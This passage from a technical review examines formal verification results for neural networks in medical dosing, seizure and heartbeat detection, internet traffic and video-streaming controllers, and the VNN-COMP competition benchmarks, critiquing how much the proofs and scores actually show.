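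| The same | 109–180 | holds | holds (Marabou, 16 days) |
| At most 230 after insulin of 5 at the start of the hour | 212–230 | fails | holds |
| At most 230 after insulin of 5 at the end of the hour | 211–220 | holds | holds |
| Below 220 after insulin of 5 at the end of the hour | 212–222 | holds | fails |
| Above 210 after a meal of 20 | exactly 180 | fails | holds |
| Above 200 after a meal of 20 | exactly 180 | holds | holds |
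| Above 200 after a meal of 20 | 180–183 | fails | holds |

Several of these proofs establish very little. In the two rows with glucose at exactly 180, the insulin doses and meals are also fixed, so the property covers a single input, which anyone could check by running the network once. The property in the fourth row allows predicted glucose to rise from 220 to 230 after a large insulin dose, so a network that ignored insulin could pass. The comparison of two copies by Kushner and colleagues is therefore a better test of insulin's effect.

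The researchers also weakened the safety case by choosing the thresholds after seeing the results. Requirements should come from medicine, but the researchers partly fitted them to the network. They acknowledge that choosing thresholds needs doctors and other experts.

The 16-day proof shows that exact verification can be slow. The researchers used Marabou for it because nnenum stopped with an error on that property. The network has about as many ReLUs as the one that doses vancomycin. Sirman and colleagues cite a competition report for the claim that Marabou can handle networks with up to 68 million nodes, but users evidently can't predict how long a proof will take from the number of nodes. Bagheri and colleagues describe the times for the other properties only as "fast enough".

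A low average error can't replace these checks. In the study's simulated data, 99.75% of samples were in the normal range and only 0.11% were low, so a network could predict low glucose badly and still have a very small average error. The data also included nobody elderly or over 118 kg, so by the researchers' own criteria it did not represent all patients.

### Networks that detect seizures and abnormal heartbeats

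A glucose predictor has a few dozen inputs, each with a medical meaning, but a network that reads brain waves may have thousands, so researchers verify local robustness instead. Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024) used two sets of recordings in *VNN*. For epileptic seizures, they trained a separate network for each of 23 patients, with 2,048 inputs from two pairs of scalp electrodes. For abnormal heart rhythms, they trained networks for 14 patients, with 320 inputs each. All are small convolutional networks with a further layer of 40 units.

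The researchers' aim was to change trained networks so that verifiers can prove more about them. They go through the network layer by layer and use linear programming to find weights with the smallest total size, which sets many weights to zero. The new weights must meet three conditions for every recording in a validation set:

- Each unit's value stays the same or changes only by a small permitted amount.
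- Each ReLU stays on or off as before.
- The network still gives the correct label.

The weights usually far outnumber the recordings, so many sets of weights satisfy these conditions and the method can pick a sparse one. The conditions apply only to the validation recordings, so the "hard robustness guarantees" in the paper's title don't extend to other recordings. On those, average accuracy fell from 85.7% to 82.5% for the seizure networks and rose from 91.5% to 92.0% for the heart networks.

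Simply deleting small weights worked less well. Removing about as many weights from the seizure networks this way reduced accuracy to 68.4%. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis had avoided such a loss in their power-grid networks by retraining after each round of removals.

After the change, the verifiers proved robustness for up to 24 times as many seizure recordings and up to 34 times as many heart recordings, depending on the noise level. Large ratios are easy to reach when the starting number is close to zero. In the same study's tests on handwritten digits, a 76-fold increase was a rise from 0.5% to 38% of the images.

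None of the medical results is exact. Baninajjar and colleagues used ERAN and SafeDeep on these networks, and both tools are sound but incomplete. The sparser networks may therefore be more robust, or they may only be easier for these tools to bound. The same uncertainty applies to the power-flow networks trained against a penalty.

One exact experiment helps to separate these explanations, although it used the digits. The researchers gave Marabou 1,800 queries about a network with two layers of 50 units, with a limit of ten minutes per query. Marabou proved 41 queries for the original network and 1,237 for the sparser one, and time-outs fell from 954 to 288. In 269 cases, Marabou found a counterexample for the original and a proof for the sparser network, so the network had become more robust in those cases. It found no case of the reverse. On larger digit networks, more than 75% of the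 queries timed out.

### Why robustness to noise is not a correct diagnosis

A network can be perfectly robust and still be medically useless. For example, a day of brain waves contains 21,600 four-second windows. If the patient has a single one-minute seizure that day, a network that always answers "no seizure" misses it, even though the network is right in 99.93% of the windows and no amount of noise can change its answer.

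Baninajjar and colleagues partly avoid this problem by starting from recordings that the network labels correctly. But a proof about a correctly labelled recording doesn't cover the recordings that the network mislabels, and at 82.5% accuracy there are many. The accuracy figure also doesn't separate missed seizures from false alarms, which have very different consequences for a patient.

These proofs cover noise that shifts each value in the signal independently by up to a small amount. In practice, disturbances such as a loose electrode or a patient's chewing change many values together, and by much more than that. Another patient's seizures may also have a different shape, and each of these networks was trained on only one person's data. Some of those people contributed very little data; the smallest seizure set had 44 samples, of which only about nine were left for testing.

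Small changes can also matter medically, since doctors look for slight shifts in parts of a heartbeat's trace as signs of a heart attack. If the permitted noise is large enough to create or hide such a shift, a network that keeps its label is wrong. The power-grid studies had the same difficulty, but they could use a conventional calculation to settle whether a changed label was correct. A specialist would have to judge whether an altered brain recording shows a seizure, because no calculation can. Even then, there may be no right answer for a recording that a solver has constructed.

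A proof of robustness can still show that electrical noise from a sensor, if its level is known, can't by itself change the label of a given recording. Clinical tests are needed to determine whether that label is correct.

### Level of use

The vancomycin controller, the artificial-pancreas safety case and the seizure and heart networks are all at the first level, experiment only. Baninajjar and colleagues changed their networks to make verification easier, not in response to a failed proof. Sirman and colleagues similarly added a small positive amount to the network's output, because their specification also requires every dose to be greater than zero.

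Kushner and colleagues come closest to the second level. Their solver found a dangerous fault in two network designs, and they recommend a third design that rules it out. However, they trained all three for the same comparison, and they don't report that anyone withdrew a network from a device because of the result. Their glucose data came from real patients, while the two other dosing studies used only simulated patients.

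Artificial pancreas systems are in everyday use. Bagheri and colleagues listed four with regulatory approval in the United States or Europe in 2022, and one, Tandem's Control-IQ, predicted glucose by linear regression. An engineer can check whether more insulin lowers a linear formula's prediction by looking at the sign of each insulin input's coefficient. As with the surgical-robot policy, none of these studies reports that a verified network has treated or monitored a patient.

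## What has been proved about networks that control internet traffic and video streaming?

Like an artificial pancreas, a program that controls internet traffic acts on a few measurements that engineers understand, such as the share of data packets that get lost. An engineer can therefore write down which decisions would be wrong. Most of the verification research in this field concerns three networks trained by deep reinforcement learning:

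- Aurora sets the rate at which a computer sends data. If the rate is too high, packets arrive late or get lost. If it is too low, part of the connection's capacity goes unused.
- Pensieve chooses the picture quality of a video stream. The player downloads the video in chunks of about four seconds, and Pensieve picks one of six bitrates for each chunk. Playback stops if a chunk arrives too late.
- DeepRM schedules jobs on a computing cluster. At each step, it either starts a job from a queue or waits.

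Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, argue that such networks suit verification because experts have already condensed the raw data into a few informative inputs, so the networks can be small. They count 20 units in DeepRM, 48 in Aurora and 384 in Pensieve.

Aurora receives three numbers for each of its last ten decisions. The latency ratio is the current delay divided by the shortest delay seen so far, and the latency gradient shows whether the delay is growing. The sending ratio is the rate at which packets leave divided by the rate at which they arrive, so a ratio of 2 means half the packets are not getting through. A positive output raises the sending rate, a negative one lowers it, and zero leaves it unchanged.

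### Single decisions

*Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems* (Kazak, Barrett and colleagues, 2019) introduced Verily, the first verification tool for such systems. Verily translates questions about a controller into queries for Marabou. Each query took a few seconds for DeepRM, a network that schedules jobs on a computing cluster. Verily proved that DeepRM starts a large job when the whole cluster is free. It also found cases where DeepRM waited even though half the cluster was free and five small jobs were queued, and others where it attempted to start a job on a full cluster.

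DeepRM reads the state of the cluster as an image. Some values in that image are there only for display and should not affect the network's decisions. Kazak and colleagues found that certain settings of these values could trigger a bad decision even when nothing else changed.

Pensieve was harder to check because its inputs depend on one another. Download time multiplied by download speed equals the size of the chunk, and Marabou could not handle a product of two variables. The researchers therefore ran 160 queries for each property, each with fixed download times. The queries took 40 seconds on average. Neither property held. Pensieve did not always choose the highest quality when recent downloads had been fast and the player had plenty of video in reserve, and in 55 of the counterexamples it chose the lowest.

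The third system was Custard, an earlier traffic controller from Aurora's developers. Kazak and colleagues asked whether it could get stuck at a low rate on an otherwise empty connection. They searched for an unchanging history, with no lost packets, that would make the controller keep its rate. The next input would then be identical, so the controller would never speed up. Verily proved in about a minute that no such history exists. The proof does not cover longer patterns, such as a controller that alternates between two low rates.

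### Two properties that say "eventually"

Eliyahu and colleagues wrote four properties for Aurora and checked them with a new tool, whiRL. Three of them concern what the controller does in the long run. The least demanding only requires it to change its rate eventually when conditions are excellent. The other two also specify the direction of the change:

- **Excellent conditions eventually raise the rate.** Suppose that every latency gradient in the history is between −0.01 and 0.01, every latency ratio is between 1 and 1.01, and every sending ratio is exactly 1. If these conditions persist, the output must eventually be positive.
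- **Poor conditions eventually lower the rate.** Suppose that the latency values are in the same ranges but every sending ratio is at least 2. If these conditions persist, the output must eventually be negative.

Heavy loss with little delay occurs when routers on the path have small buffers and discard surplus packets instead of holding them.

Properties of this kind are called liveness properties, while a safety property forbids a bad decision at any time. whiRL checks liveness properties with bounded model checking. It chains k copies of the network and looks for a run of at most k steps that contains no good decision and returns to its starting state. Such a loop can repeat forever, so it breaks the property. If there is no such loop within k steps, a longer loop or a run that never repeats exactly could still break the property.

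Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added k-induction, which can prove that a system will always return to a good decision. Their tool, whiRL 2.0, looks for any k consecutive steps without a good decision, whether or not they form a loop. If there are none, the system makes at least one good decision in every k steps, however long it runs.

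For example, suppose a controller sees only the last two sending ratios, a and then b, both between 2 and 3. It lowers the rate if a − b − 0.4 is negative, so it fails to lower the rate whenever the ratio has just dropped by 0.4 or more.

- With k = 1, there is a failure, for example when the ratio drops from 3 to 2.6.
- With k = 2, the ratios 3, 2.6 and 2.2 give two failures in a row.
- With k = 3, the next ratio would have to be 1.8 or less, which is outside the range.

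The controller lowers its rate at least once in any three steps. Bounded model checking would never find a loop here, because a ratio that drops at every step can't return to its starting value. But it couldn't prove the property either, however large the bound k. If the formula were just a − b, a constant ratio of 2.5 would keep the output at zero forever, and bounded model checking would find this loop immediately.

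### Results for Aurora

| Property | Eliyahu and colleagues | Amir and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent conditions eventually change the rate | no violation for k up to 10 (seconds) | not reported |
| Excellent conditions eventually raise the rate | violated at k = 2 (seconds) | proved at k = 2 (seconds) |
| Poor conditions lower the rate at once | violated at k = 1 (seconds) | not reported |
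| Poor conditions eventually lower the rate | no violation for k up to 8 (up to hours); time-out after 24 hours at 9 and 10 | proved at k = 5 (about 4.5 hours) |

The proof in the last row involves five copies of the network, with 240 ReLUs in total. The copies share most of their inputs because each step drops the oldest three numbers and adds three new ones, so five steps involve 42 numbers instead of 150. The Turtlebot study used a similar overlap when its robot turned on the spot.

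The results in the second row contradict each other if they concern the same network and the same ranges. Eliyahu and colleagues found that Aurora could keep lowering its rate in excellent conditions until it reached the minimum. In such a run, Aurora goes two consecutive steps without raising its rate, which the later proof rules out. Neither group explains the difference. Amir and colleagues define the latency ranges using an unspecified ε, so their ranges may have been narrower. They may also have checked a differently trained network. Aurora's original network uses tanh, which Marabou did not support, so Eliyahu and colleagues retrained it with ReLUs.

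Neither property requires much of the controller. A sending ratio of 2 is extreme, so the proof about poor conditions doesn't cover a connection that loses a tenth of its packets. The requirement to eventually raise the rate also sets no minimum increase. If Aurora alternately cut its rate by 10% and raised it by 1%, it would satisfy this requirement even though its rate would shrink by about 9% every two steps.

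These proofs need no model of the physical system, which is an advantage over those for cruise control and drug dosing. The verifier lets the next measurements take any value within the stated conditions, so the result holds however the rest of the internet reacts.

### Searching for the limits of good behaviour

An invariant is a condition that, once true, stays true after every step, like the marked sets in the section on safety certificates. Invariants are generally hard to find. Amir and colleagues look for them with a binary search, for which the user must choose the inputs or outputs to vary.

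In the example with two sending ratios, one could use the verifier to find how high the lowest ratio must be for the controller to always lower its rate. The verifier finds counterexamples for ratios from 2 to 3 and from 2.5 to 3. It finds a proof for ratios from 2.75 to 3, because that range is too narrow for a drop of 0.4. Testing lower bounds between 2.5 and 2.75 narrows the limit to 2.6.

Two searches on Aurora took a few seconds each. One was for the largest rate cut the network can make in a single step when conditions are excellent, and the other was for the sending ratio above which it always lowers its rate. The answers are bounds on one decision, like the output ranges in the power-flow studies, so calling them "invariants" overstates what they show.

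The searches also found differences between several Aurora networks that had learned from the same data and earned similar rewards. Some failed to lower the rate only if the highest sending ratio in the history was at least twice the lowest. For others, the failure depended only on the absolute size of the ratios. These networks would react differently to the same unfamiliar connection, and no one could tell this from their training rewards.

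### Pensieve and DeepRM again

Eliyahu and colleagues found that Pensieve could stream a whole short video at the lowest quality even in good conditions. They found such a case for every length they tried, up to a 36-second video in which every chunk had downloaded quickly. They suspect that the reward used in training penalizes interruptions so heavily that the network becomes too cautious. For poor conditions, they found no case in which it kept choosing a higher quality. The checks took between a few seconds and about an hour.

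Amir and colleagues then reported a proof for poor conditions, which took about 20 minutes. They describe the property as requiring Pensieve to lower the quality, but the formula only rules out the highest of the six levels, so the second highest would pass. The proof also covers only download times from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1, with the same time for every chunk in the history, so it does not cover a connection that alternates between 5 and 12 seconds.

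Their result for DeepRM is more informative. They allowed any level of cluster use and filled the queue with five identical jobs. Within seconds, the verifier proved that the network always ranks starting job 2 above waiting. DeepRM therefore never waits in this situation, even when the cluster is full, so the earlier counterexamples on a full cluster showed the network's normal behaviour rather than rare exceptions.

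This proof also rules out a case that Verily had found, in which DeepRM waits with half the cluster free, so the two studies must have used different weights or different input ranges.

### Choosing networks that agree

In *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023) used verification to choose among networks without specifying what good behaviour is. They trained several networks for the same task, changing only the random starting point, and kept those that agreed with one another on unfamiliar inputs. They hypothesised that good decision rules resemble each other more than bad ones do.

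For two networks N1 and N2, they compute the smallest α such that

|N1(x) − N2(x)| ≤ α for every x in the chosen range.

The method finds α by binary search with a verifier. Each network's score is its average α against all the others. The method removes the quarter of the networks with the highest scores, recalculates the scores and repeats. The Turtlebot study also used a verifier to filter policies, but that required specifying what counts as a collision or a loop.

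One test used Cartpole, a standard exercise in which a network balances a pole on a moving cart. All 16 networks did well on a short track like the one used in training. The researchers then allowed cart positions about four times as far from the centre, and the method kept three networks. In 20,000 trials on a longer, shifted track, only five of the 16 did well, including all three that the method kept. Three networks chosen at random would all have come from those five about 2% of the time. The researchers report that the method also ranked Aurora controllers successfully and worked better than gradient-based methods.

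Networks can also agree because they share a fault. If Pensieve streams at low quality because of its reward, other networks trained with that reward would probably do the same, so they would agree with one another and the method would keep them. The method detects faults that depend on the random starting point, but not those that come from the reward or the training data.

### Comparing two runs over a whole range

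The checks of Pensieve and DeepRM mostly examined what the network does in one fixed situation. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) instead compares two runs of the same network on slightly different inputs from a wide range, as the glucose study did. An engineer can then require, for instance, that Pensieve not choose a much lower video quality when download speed rises, without having to specify which quality is right.

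Pensieve chooses the bitrate whose output is largest, and verifiers handle this poorly when they don't know in advance which output that will be. The researchers' tool, diffRL, therefore makes a separate query for every forbidden pair of choices. For Pensieve, the researchers forbade drops of three or more levels. Pensieve has six levels, so there are six such pairs and six queries. In each query, the verifier checks whether some input makes the network pick the first choice in one run and the second in the other. The property holds exactly when no such input exists for any pair, so splitting it into queries loses no precision.

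The tolerance is wide enough to allow a drop of two levels, from 4,300 to 1,850 kilobits per second, even when the download speed has risen.

Zangooei and colleagues tested two Pensieve networks, one with layers of 128 units and one with layers of 64, which earned nearly identical rewards. With a limit of ten minutes per query, the solvers Gurobi and α,β-CROWN left about 45% fewer queries unanswered for the smaller network. The two solvers often succeeded on different queries, and for the larger network, only one of them found an answer in about 60% of the resolved cases. More training usually helped the network satisfy the property about download speed, but some queries proved safe earlier in training later became unsafe, as had happened with the Turtlebot policies.

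The Aurora network tested had nine inputs and two layers of 128 ReLUs. Aurora draws its action at random around a mean that the network supplies, so the properties concern this mean. A property is violated if changing inputs by at most 0.01 can move the mean from clearly positive to clearly negative, which would tend to make Aurora slow down instead of speed up. The three properties differ in which inputs may change. When each input could vary over 70% of its range, Marabou, Gurobi and α,β-CROWN each proved all three properties. Over the full range, Gurobi found a violation of each property, while Marabou and α,β-CROWN ran out of time.

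The proofs cover 70% of the range of each of the nine inputs, but only about 4% of the volume of the input space (0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04). If the researchers trimmed each range equally at both ends, as they did for Pensieve, the proofs leave out connections with the shortest possible delay and no lost packets, the excellent conditions that the earlier studies examined.

The most striking counterexample came from CMARS, which uses a neural network to divide a mobile network's radio capacity among groups of users. When the mobile network was nearly idle, changing the inputs, which range from 0 to 1, by no more than 0.001 raised one group's share from 3 units to 29, out of about 30. Measurement noise could cause a change that small. Gurobi answered every query for the CMARS neural networks with two layers of 32 ReLUs but timed out on some queries for those with three layers. On one of the three-layer networks,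 Marabou found up to 30% more violations than Gurobi.

### Who writes the property

Engineers wrote all of these properties by hand, and some of the numbers in them are arbitrary. Eliyahu and colleagues call their choice of 0.01 for Aurora's latency "fairly ad hoc". They suggest searching for the ranges in which a property holds, as Amir and colleagues later did. An engineer still has to decide whether the ranges found by such a search are good enough.

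Properties can also come from a labelled dataset, which records the right output for many inputs. Zangooei and colleagues mention AutoSpec as an example. Reinforcement learning has no such labels, since nobody knows the best sending rate for each situation in advance.

They suggest looking for candidate requirements in the trained network itself. If its output nearly always rises with a certain input on recorded traffic, a tool could propose requiring that it always do so. This would save work, but it could also turn a network's mistake into a requirement. Two of the glucose predictors had learned that insulin can raise glucose, and such a tool might have proposed that as a requirement, so an expert would still have to confirm the direction.

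Properties that compare two runs are easier to write because they need only a direction and a tolerance, but they are also weaker. Zangooei and colleagues concede that a network with a constant output would satisfy them. A version of Pensieve with a constant output could stream every video at the lowest quality.

### Level of use

The studies of single decisions, long runs and symbolic properties are at the first level, experiment only. Eliyahu and colleagues also proposed using the properties to decide when training can stop. When they tried this on Aurora, the properties that held at the end of training already held after the first of seven episodes, and the others never held. Longer training would not have fixed those failures, but the researchers did not try changing the reward.

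The selection method reaches the second level because it used verification results to discard networks, though in an experiment, not in a service with users.

Michael Schapira, who helped develop Aurora, also co-wrote the Verily and whiRL studies, so the results reached someone who could have acted on them. None of the studies reports that an internet or video provider changed a controller or put one into service because of a proof. Kazak and colleagues caution that some of these systems have extra rules that override the network's bad decisions, so a counterexample for the network doesn't always mean the whole system would fail.

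## Do the industrial benchmarks of the annual verification competition show that tools are ready for use?

Most of the studies so far tried one or two verifiers on networks the researchers had picked themselves, which makes the tools hard to compare. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020, runs many tools on the same instances. Some of its benchmarks (sets of related instances) come from the fields covered above, such as power grids, cars and video streaming.

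The word "industrial" overstates these benchmarks' connection to industry. Ladner and colleagues name only one company among the proposers for 2026, Collins Aerospace, and its networks are for aircraft. The proposers they name outside aviation are mostly university researchers.

### Rules and scoring

Whoever proposes a benchmark supplies trained networks, properties and a time limit for each instance. The time limits within one benchmark should add up to no more than six hours, though two benchmarks exceeded this in 2026. The teams that enter tools then vote on the benchmarks. Benchmarks with votes from at least half the teams form the regular track, which had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances in 2026. Another six benchmarks, with 245 instances, formed an extended track.

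The organisers run every tool themselves on cloud machines that cost the same. For example, a team can choose 64 virtual processors without a graphics processor, or 32 with one.

A correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and no answer scores zero. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. They usually don't know the right answers in advance, so when tools disagree, the tool reporting a violation must supply a counterexample for them to re-run.

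A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, so it can expect to gain points by guessing if its guess has more than a 15/16 chance of being right, or about 94%. An engineer responsible for a car's brakes couldn't accept one false proof in 16. The incentive to guess is even stronger for proofs, because a tool loses points for a false "holds" only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

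### Results outside aviation

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular instances (94%) and all 245 in the extended track. The table gives its results on nine application benchmarks, with average time limits calculated from each benchmark's total time.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Instances | Time limit | Proved | Counterexample | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
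| ml4acopf (power flow) | 22–402 | 4,000–680,000 | 69 | 10 min | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic signs | 2,700–12,288 | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 8 min | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| YOLO (object detection) | 8,112 | unclear | 72 | 5 min | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Adaptive cruise control | not given | not given | 50 | 100 s | 34 | 16 | 0 |
| MetaRoom (indoor camera) | 5,376 | 0.5–7.4 million | 100 | 3.5 min | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| cersyve (safety certificates) | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | 12 | 90 s | 6 | 6 | 0 |
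| LSNC (drone stability) | 6 | 275 | 80 | 27 s | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| safeNLP (chatbot questions) | 30 | 4,000 | 1,080 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| NN4Sys (databases, video) | 1–308 | 33,000–37 million | 194 | 2 min | 194 | 0 | 0 |

Together these are 1,685 of 1,702 instances, or 99%. Almost two-thirds of them come from safeNLP, but the share is still 97% without it.

A case counts as solved when the tool gives a correct answer, even if that answer is a counterexample showing that the network fails. A verifier can therefore get a perfect score on networks that are unfit for use. In 744 of the solved cases, the answer was a counterexample, and on safeNLP, 61% of the properties are false.

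Few tools come close to the winner. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 regular instances solved and PyRAT came third with 2,679, but the median tool solved only 1,776, or 53%. On LSNC, only the top two tools proved anything. These results are good evidence for one or two tools, but much weaker evidence for verifiers in general.

Images remain the main obstacle. Of the 209 regular instances that α,β-CROWN did not solve, all but two involve networks that classify, detect or generate images.

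### Power flow, controllers and databases

Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology and Los Alamos National Laboratory proposed the ml4acopf benchmark, whose networks predict solutions to AC optimal power flow. The loads vary around one known pattern, and the property limits how far the prediction may violate the rules on power balance, line flows, generator outputs or voltages. The competition's older file format couldn't express sines and cosines, so the researchers added layers that calculate the violation from the grid's equations.

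The 62 proofs are an advance on the earlier solver, which failed to find the worst line overload on a 39-bus grid. However, ml4acopf requires only a yes-or-no answer about loads near one pattern, which is probably easier to get than an exact maximum.

The permitted violation is also somewhat arbitrary. The proposers adjusted it and the size of the load changes based on whether a simple gradient attack could easily find a counterexample. A utility would base the permitted violation on its equipment and the load changes on its forecasts.

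The cersyve benchmark, from researchers at Tsinghua University and Carnegie Mellon University, is closer to what an engineer needs. Each network combines a learned safety certificate with the controller and a model of the system's motion. The verifier must prove both certificate conditions over the whole bounded range of states, rather than only near a few samples. The systems are small, with at most six state variables.

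LSNC, proposed by the α,β-CROWN team, concerns the Lyapunov stability of a controller for a drone that moves in a vertical plane. The drone's equations of motion contain sines and cosines, so the proposers trained a small ReLU network to approximate them. The 68 proofs apply to this approximation. Extending them to the original equations would require bounding the approximation error and showing that the property holds with a margin larger than that bound.

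The α,β-CROWN team also proposed NN4Sys, with researchers at Northeastern University. Its networks predict where a database has stored a record, estimate how many rows a query will return, and choose the bitrate of a video stream. The properties limit the prediction error or require the output to rise with an input.

The original database index is a tree in which a first network decides which of several others makes the prediction. This selection step was hard to verify, so the proposers trained one larger network to replace the tree. A proof about the larger network doesn't apply to the tree, because the weights are different. A user with a real index would have to work out which keys go to which network and verify each part separately.

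The cruise-control benchmark has no description and no named proposer. Its name and its use of the competition's new format suggest that the property is non-linear, like the braking-distance condition used by Teuber and colleagues. They had to build a special procedure for such conditions in 2024, so it would be useful progress if general tools could now handle them. Without a description, readers cannot judge whether the property is related to preventing a crash.

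### Cameras and text

MetaRoom, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon and the University of Illinois, contains networks that recognise indoor objects from a robot's camera. The label must stay the same when the camera moves slightly along one axis or turns around another. These changes are far smaller than a robot camera's normal vibration. One movement, for example, is 0.00001 m, less than the width of a human hair. The turns can be as small as 0.00025°, which would shift the image by about one four-thousandth of a column if its 56 columns covered 60°.

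The proposers also simplified the set of images. A camera that moves along one axis produces a one-dimensional family of images, but the benchmark lets each of the 5,376 pixel values vary independently within its own range. A proof for this larger set also covers the real movement. A counterexample may not be a real failure, though, because it may be an image that no camera position produces. Ghalan and colleagues avoided this problem in their fog tests by keeping a single variable.

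The YOLO benchmark, from the α,β-CROWN team, uses a cut-down version of a well-known object detector. The proposers replaced the layers that extract features from the image with a much smaller set, and the images are only 52 × 52 pixels. (Ladner and colleagues list between 22,000 and 37 million parameters, an impossible range for a single network.)

The detector outputs 845 possible boxes around objects. The property holds if the detector still assigns the same object to at least one box with enough confidence. As described, the property doesn't require that box to be in the right place, and it allows any number of false detections in the others. The 66 proofs therefore fall far short of showing that detection is safe.

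The traffic-sign networks are the ones Postovan and Erașcu entered in 2023. No tool proved any of them robust on any image in 2023 or 2026. In 2026, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, Vibecheck 22 and PyRAT one. Better tools could prove at most nine of the 45 properties, because the counterexamples show that the others are false.

Casadio, Komendantskaya and two colleagues proposed the safeNLP benchmark, which covers questions to chatbots. One of its datasets contains questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and the other contains medical queries. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with 128 ReLUs classifies that list.

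To create a property, the proposers wrote several versions of a sentence, including paraphrases and versions with typing errors. They then drew the smallest box containing the numbers that represent these versions. The network must give every point in the box the right label. In one dimension, for example, if three versions of a question produced the values 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the box would run from 0.2 to 0.6. The proof would not cover a fourth version at 0.7, and a counterexample at 0.45 might not correspond to any sentence.

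Although the proposers had trained the networks against attacks inside such boxes, 662 of the 1,080 properties fail. The verification does not include the language model, so a proof can be applied to a new wording only after someone runs the model and checks that the result falls inside the box.

### How proposers choose the instances

Many benchmark proposers select instances by difficulty, so the share a tool solves can't predict how often it would succeed on a user's problems. For example, when the α,β-CROWN team selected instances for the competition's vision transformers (image networks with an architecture like that of language models), it left out every instance that basic bound propagation could easily prove and every instance where a strong gradient attack found a counterexample.

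Other proposers make problems harder on purpose. Relusplitter, a benchmark from George Mason University, rewrites a network to have more undecided ReLUs while still computing the same function. α,β-CROWN solved all 120 of its instances. An engineer would instead thin out the network to make the proof easier, as Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis did.

The competition's time limits are also stricter than those in practice. A company could wait several days for a proof before releasing a product, whereas a competition instance usually ends within minutes. The results may therefore understate what the tools can do on networks of moderate size.

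### Wrong answers

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer in the regular track in 2026. Agate had 955, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10 and SobolBox two, while α,β-CROWN and CORA had one each. Vibecheck and PyRAT had none.

These counts combine false proofs with counterexamples that are missing or fail when the organisers re-run them. False proofs are dangerous because nothing reveals them, whereas a bad counterexample only wastes time. Agate's developer reports a bug in the code that processes counterexamples, so many of its errors are probably bad counterexamples.

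NeuralSAT finished fourth despite 94 errors. It made 86 of them on safeNLP, where they reduced its points to −3,270. But a benchmark score cannot fall below zero, so those 86 errors could lower its total score by at most 100 points out of a possible 2,400.

The competition is worst at detecting false proofs when nobody knows a counterexample. Nobody knew one for any instance in NN4Sys, YOLO, the vision transformers or VGGNet16 (a large image classifier), which together account for 484 instances, or 14% of the regular ones. A tool that always answered "holds" would have received full marks on them.

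ACT reported that all 200 vision-transformer properties hold, while α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. On another image benchmark, CIFAR-100, ACT solved only about a quarter of the instances. Its vision-transformer result may be a real advance or an error, and the scoring can't show which. The proposers of the vision-transformer benchmark warn that it may not expose unsound tools.

*The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier fault in the competition version of Marabou on the same benchmark. The α,β-CROWN team discovered that Gurobi, which Marabou used for these networks, could report that no counterexample existed where one was expected. The fault concerned transformers, so it doesn't directly affect the small ReLU networks on which most application studies used Marabou.

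SoundnessBench, another benchmark set from the α,β-CROWN team, addresses the problem by hiding known counterexamples where gradient attacks rarely find them. α,β-CROWN gave its only wrong answer on this benchmark, and NeuralSAT gave eight. Tests with known answers are therefore useful even for the best tools.

### Counterexamples at the edge

A tiny tolerance can change whether an answer counts as wrong. In 2025, the organisers found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and not on another because of rounding. They therefore published two sets of results in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). In the regular track, the seven ranked tools had 62 wrong answers with no tolerance and 495 with a tolerance of one millionth.

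SobolBox caused most of the difference. It samples the network and searches for extreme outputs, and its developer describes its "holds" answers as unsound. Under the strict rule, it received credit for 795 "holds" answers on the 1,080 safeNLP instances in 2025. α,β-CROWN received credit for 647 counterexamples on the same instances, so the two tools must have contradicted each other on at least 362 of them.

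Something similar happened on CIFAR-100, where the tool NNV came first by reporting that 190 of 200 properties held. α,β-CROWN had counterexamples for 29, so the two tools' answers conflicted on at least 19 properties. NNV's wrong answers rose from 0 to 19 once the tolerance applied. For large networks, its developers had added a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the conflicts.

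The 2026 rules, described in the first section, keep borderline counterexamples in a separate class so that they can't overturn a proof. The cruise-control results appear to contain such a case. α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each received credit for 17 counterexamples. That makes 51 answers for 50 instances, so at least one property counts as both proved and violated. Under the rules, this can happen only if the counterexample, when re-run, falls short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001.

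In such a case, a carmaker could require a safety margin much larger than any rounding error and run the verifier again, without settling which answer is right. The competition, however, has to give a verdict on the property as written.

### Tuning by experts

Developers prepare their tools for the benchmarks, many of which return each year. The α,β-CROWN team publishes a separate competition version and recommends the main version for all other uses. NNV's developers choose a different sequence of methods for each benchmark, while NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no tuning. A company with a new network wouldn't have developers preparing a tool for it, and in the Lego-road study a first attempt went badly even for a group with expertise in formal methods.

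One entry, SuperSimple, gives an idea of what a non-expert can expect. It runs a gradient search for counterexamples, then tries bound propagation, and never splits cases. It solved 1,551 (46%) of the regular instances. On the application sets, its share ranged from 11% on YOLO to 76% on safeNLP, with 13% on NN4Sys and 25% on ml4acopf. These results also suggest how much the more sophisticated methods contribute on difficult properties.

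Vibecheck shows that expert help may become easier to get. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and it finished close behind α,β-CROWN with no scored errors. But many false proofs would go unnoticed in the competition, so a clean record there does not establish that a program is sound.

### Time-outs on networks trained for proof

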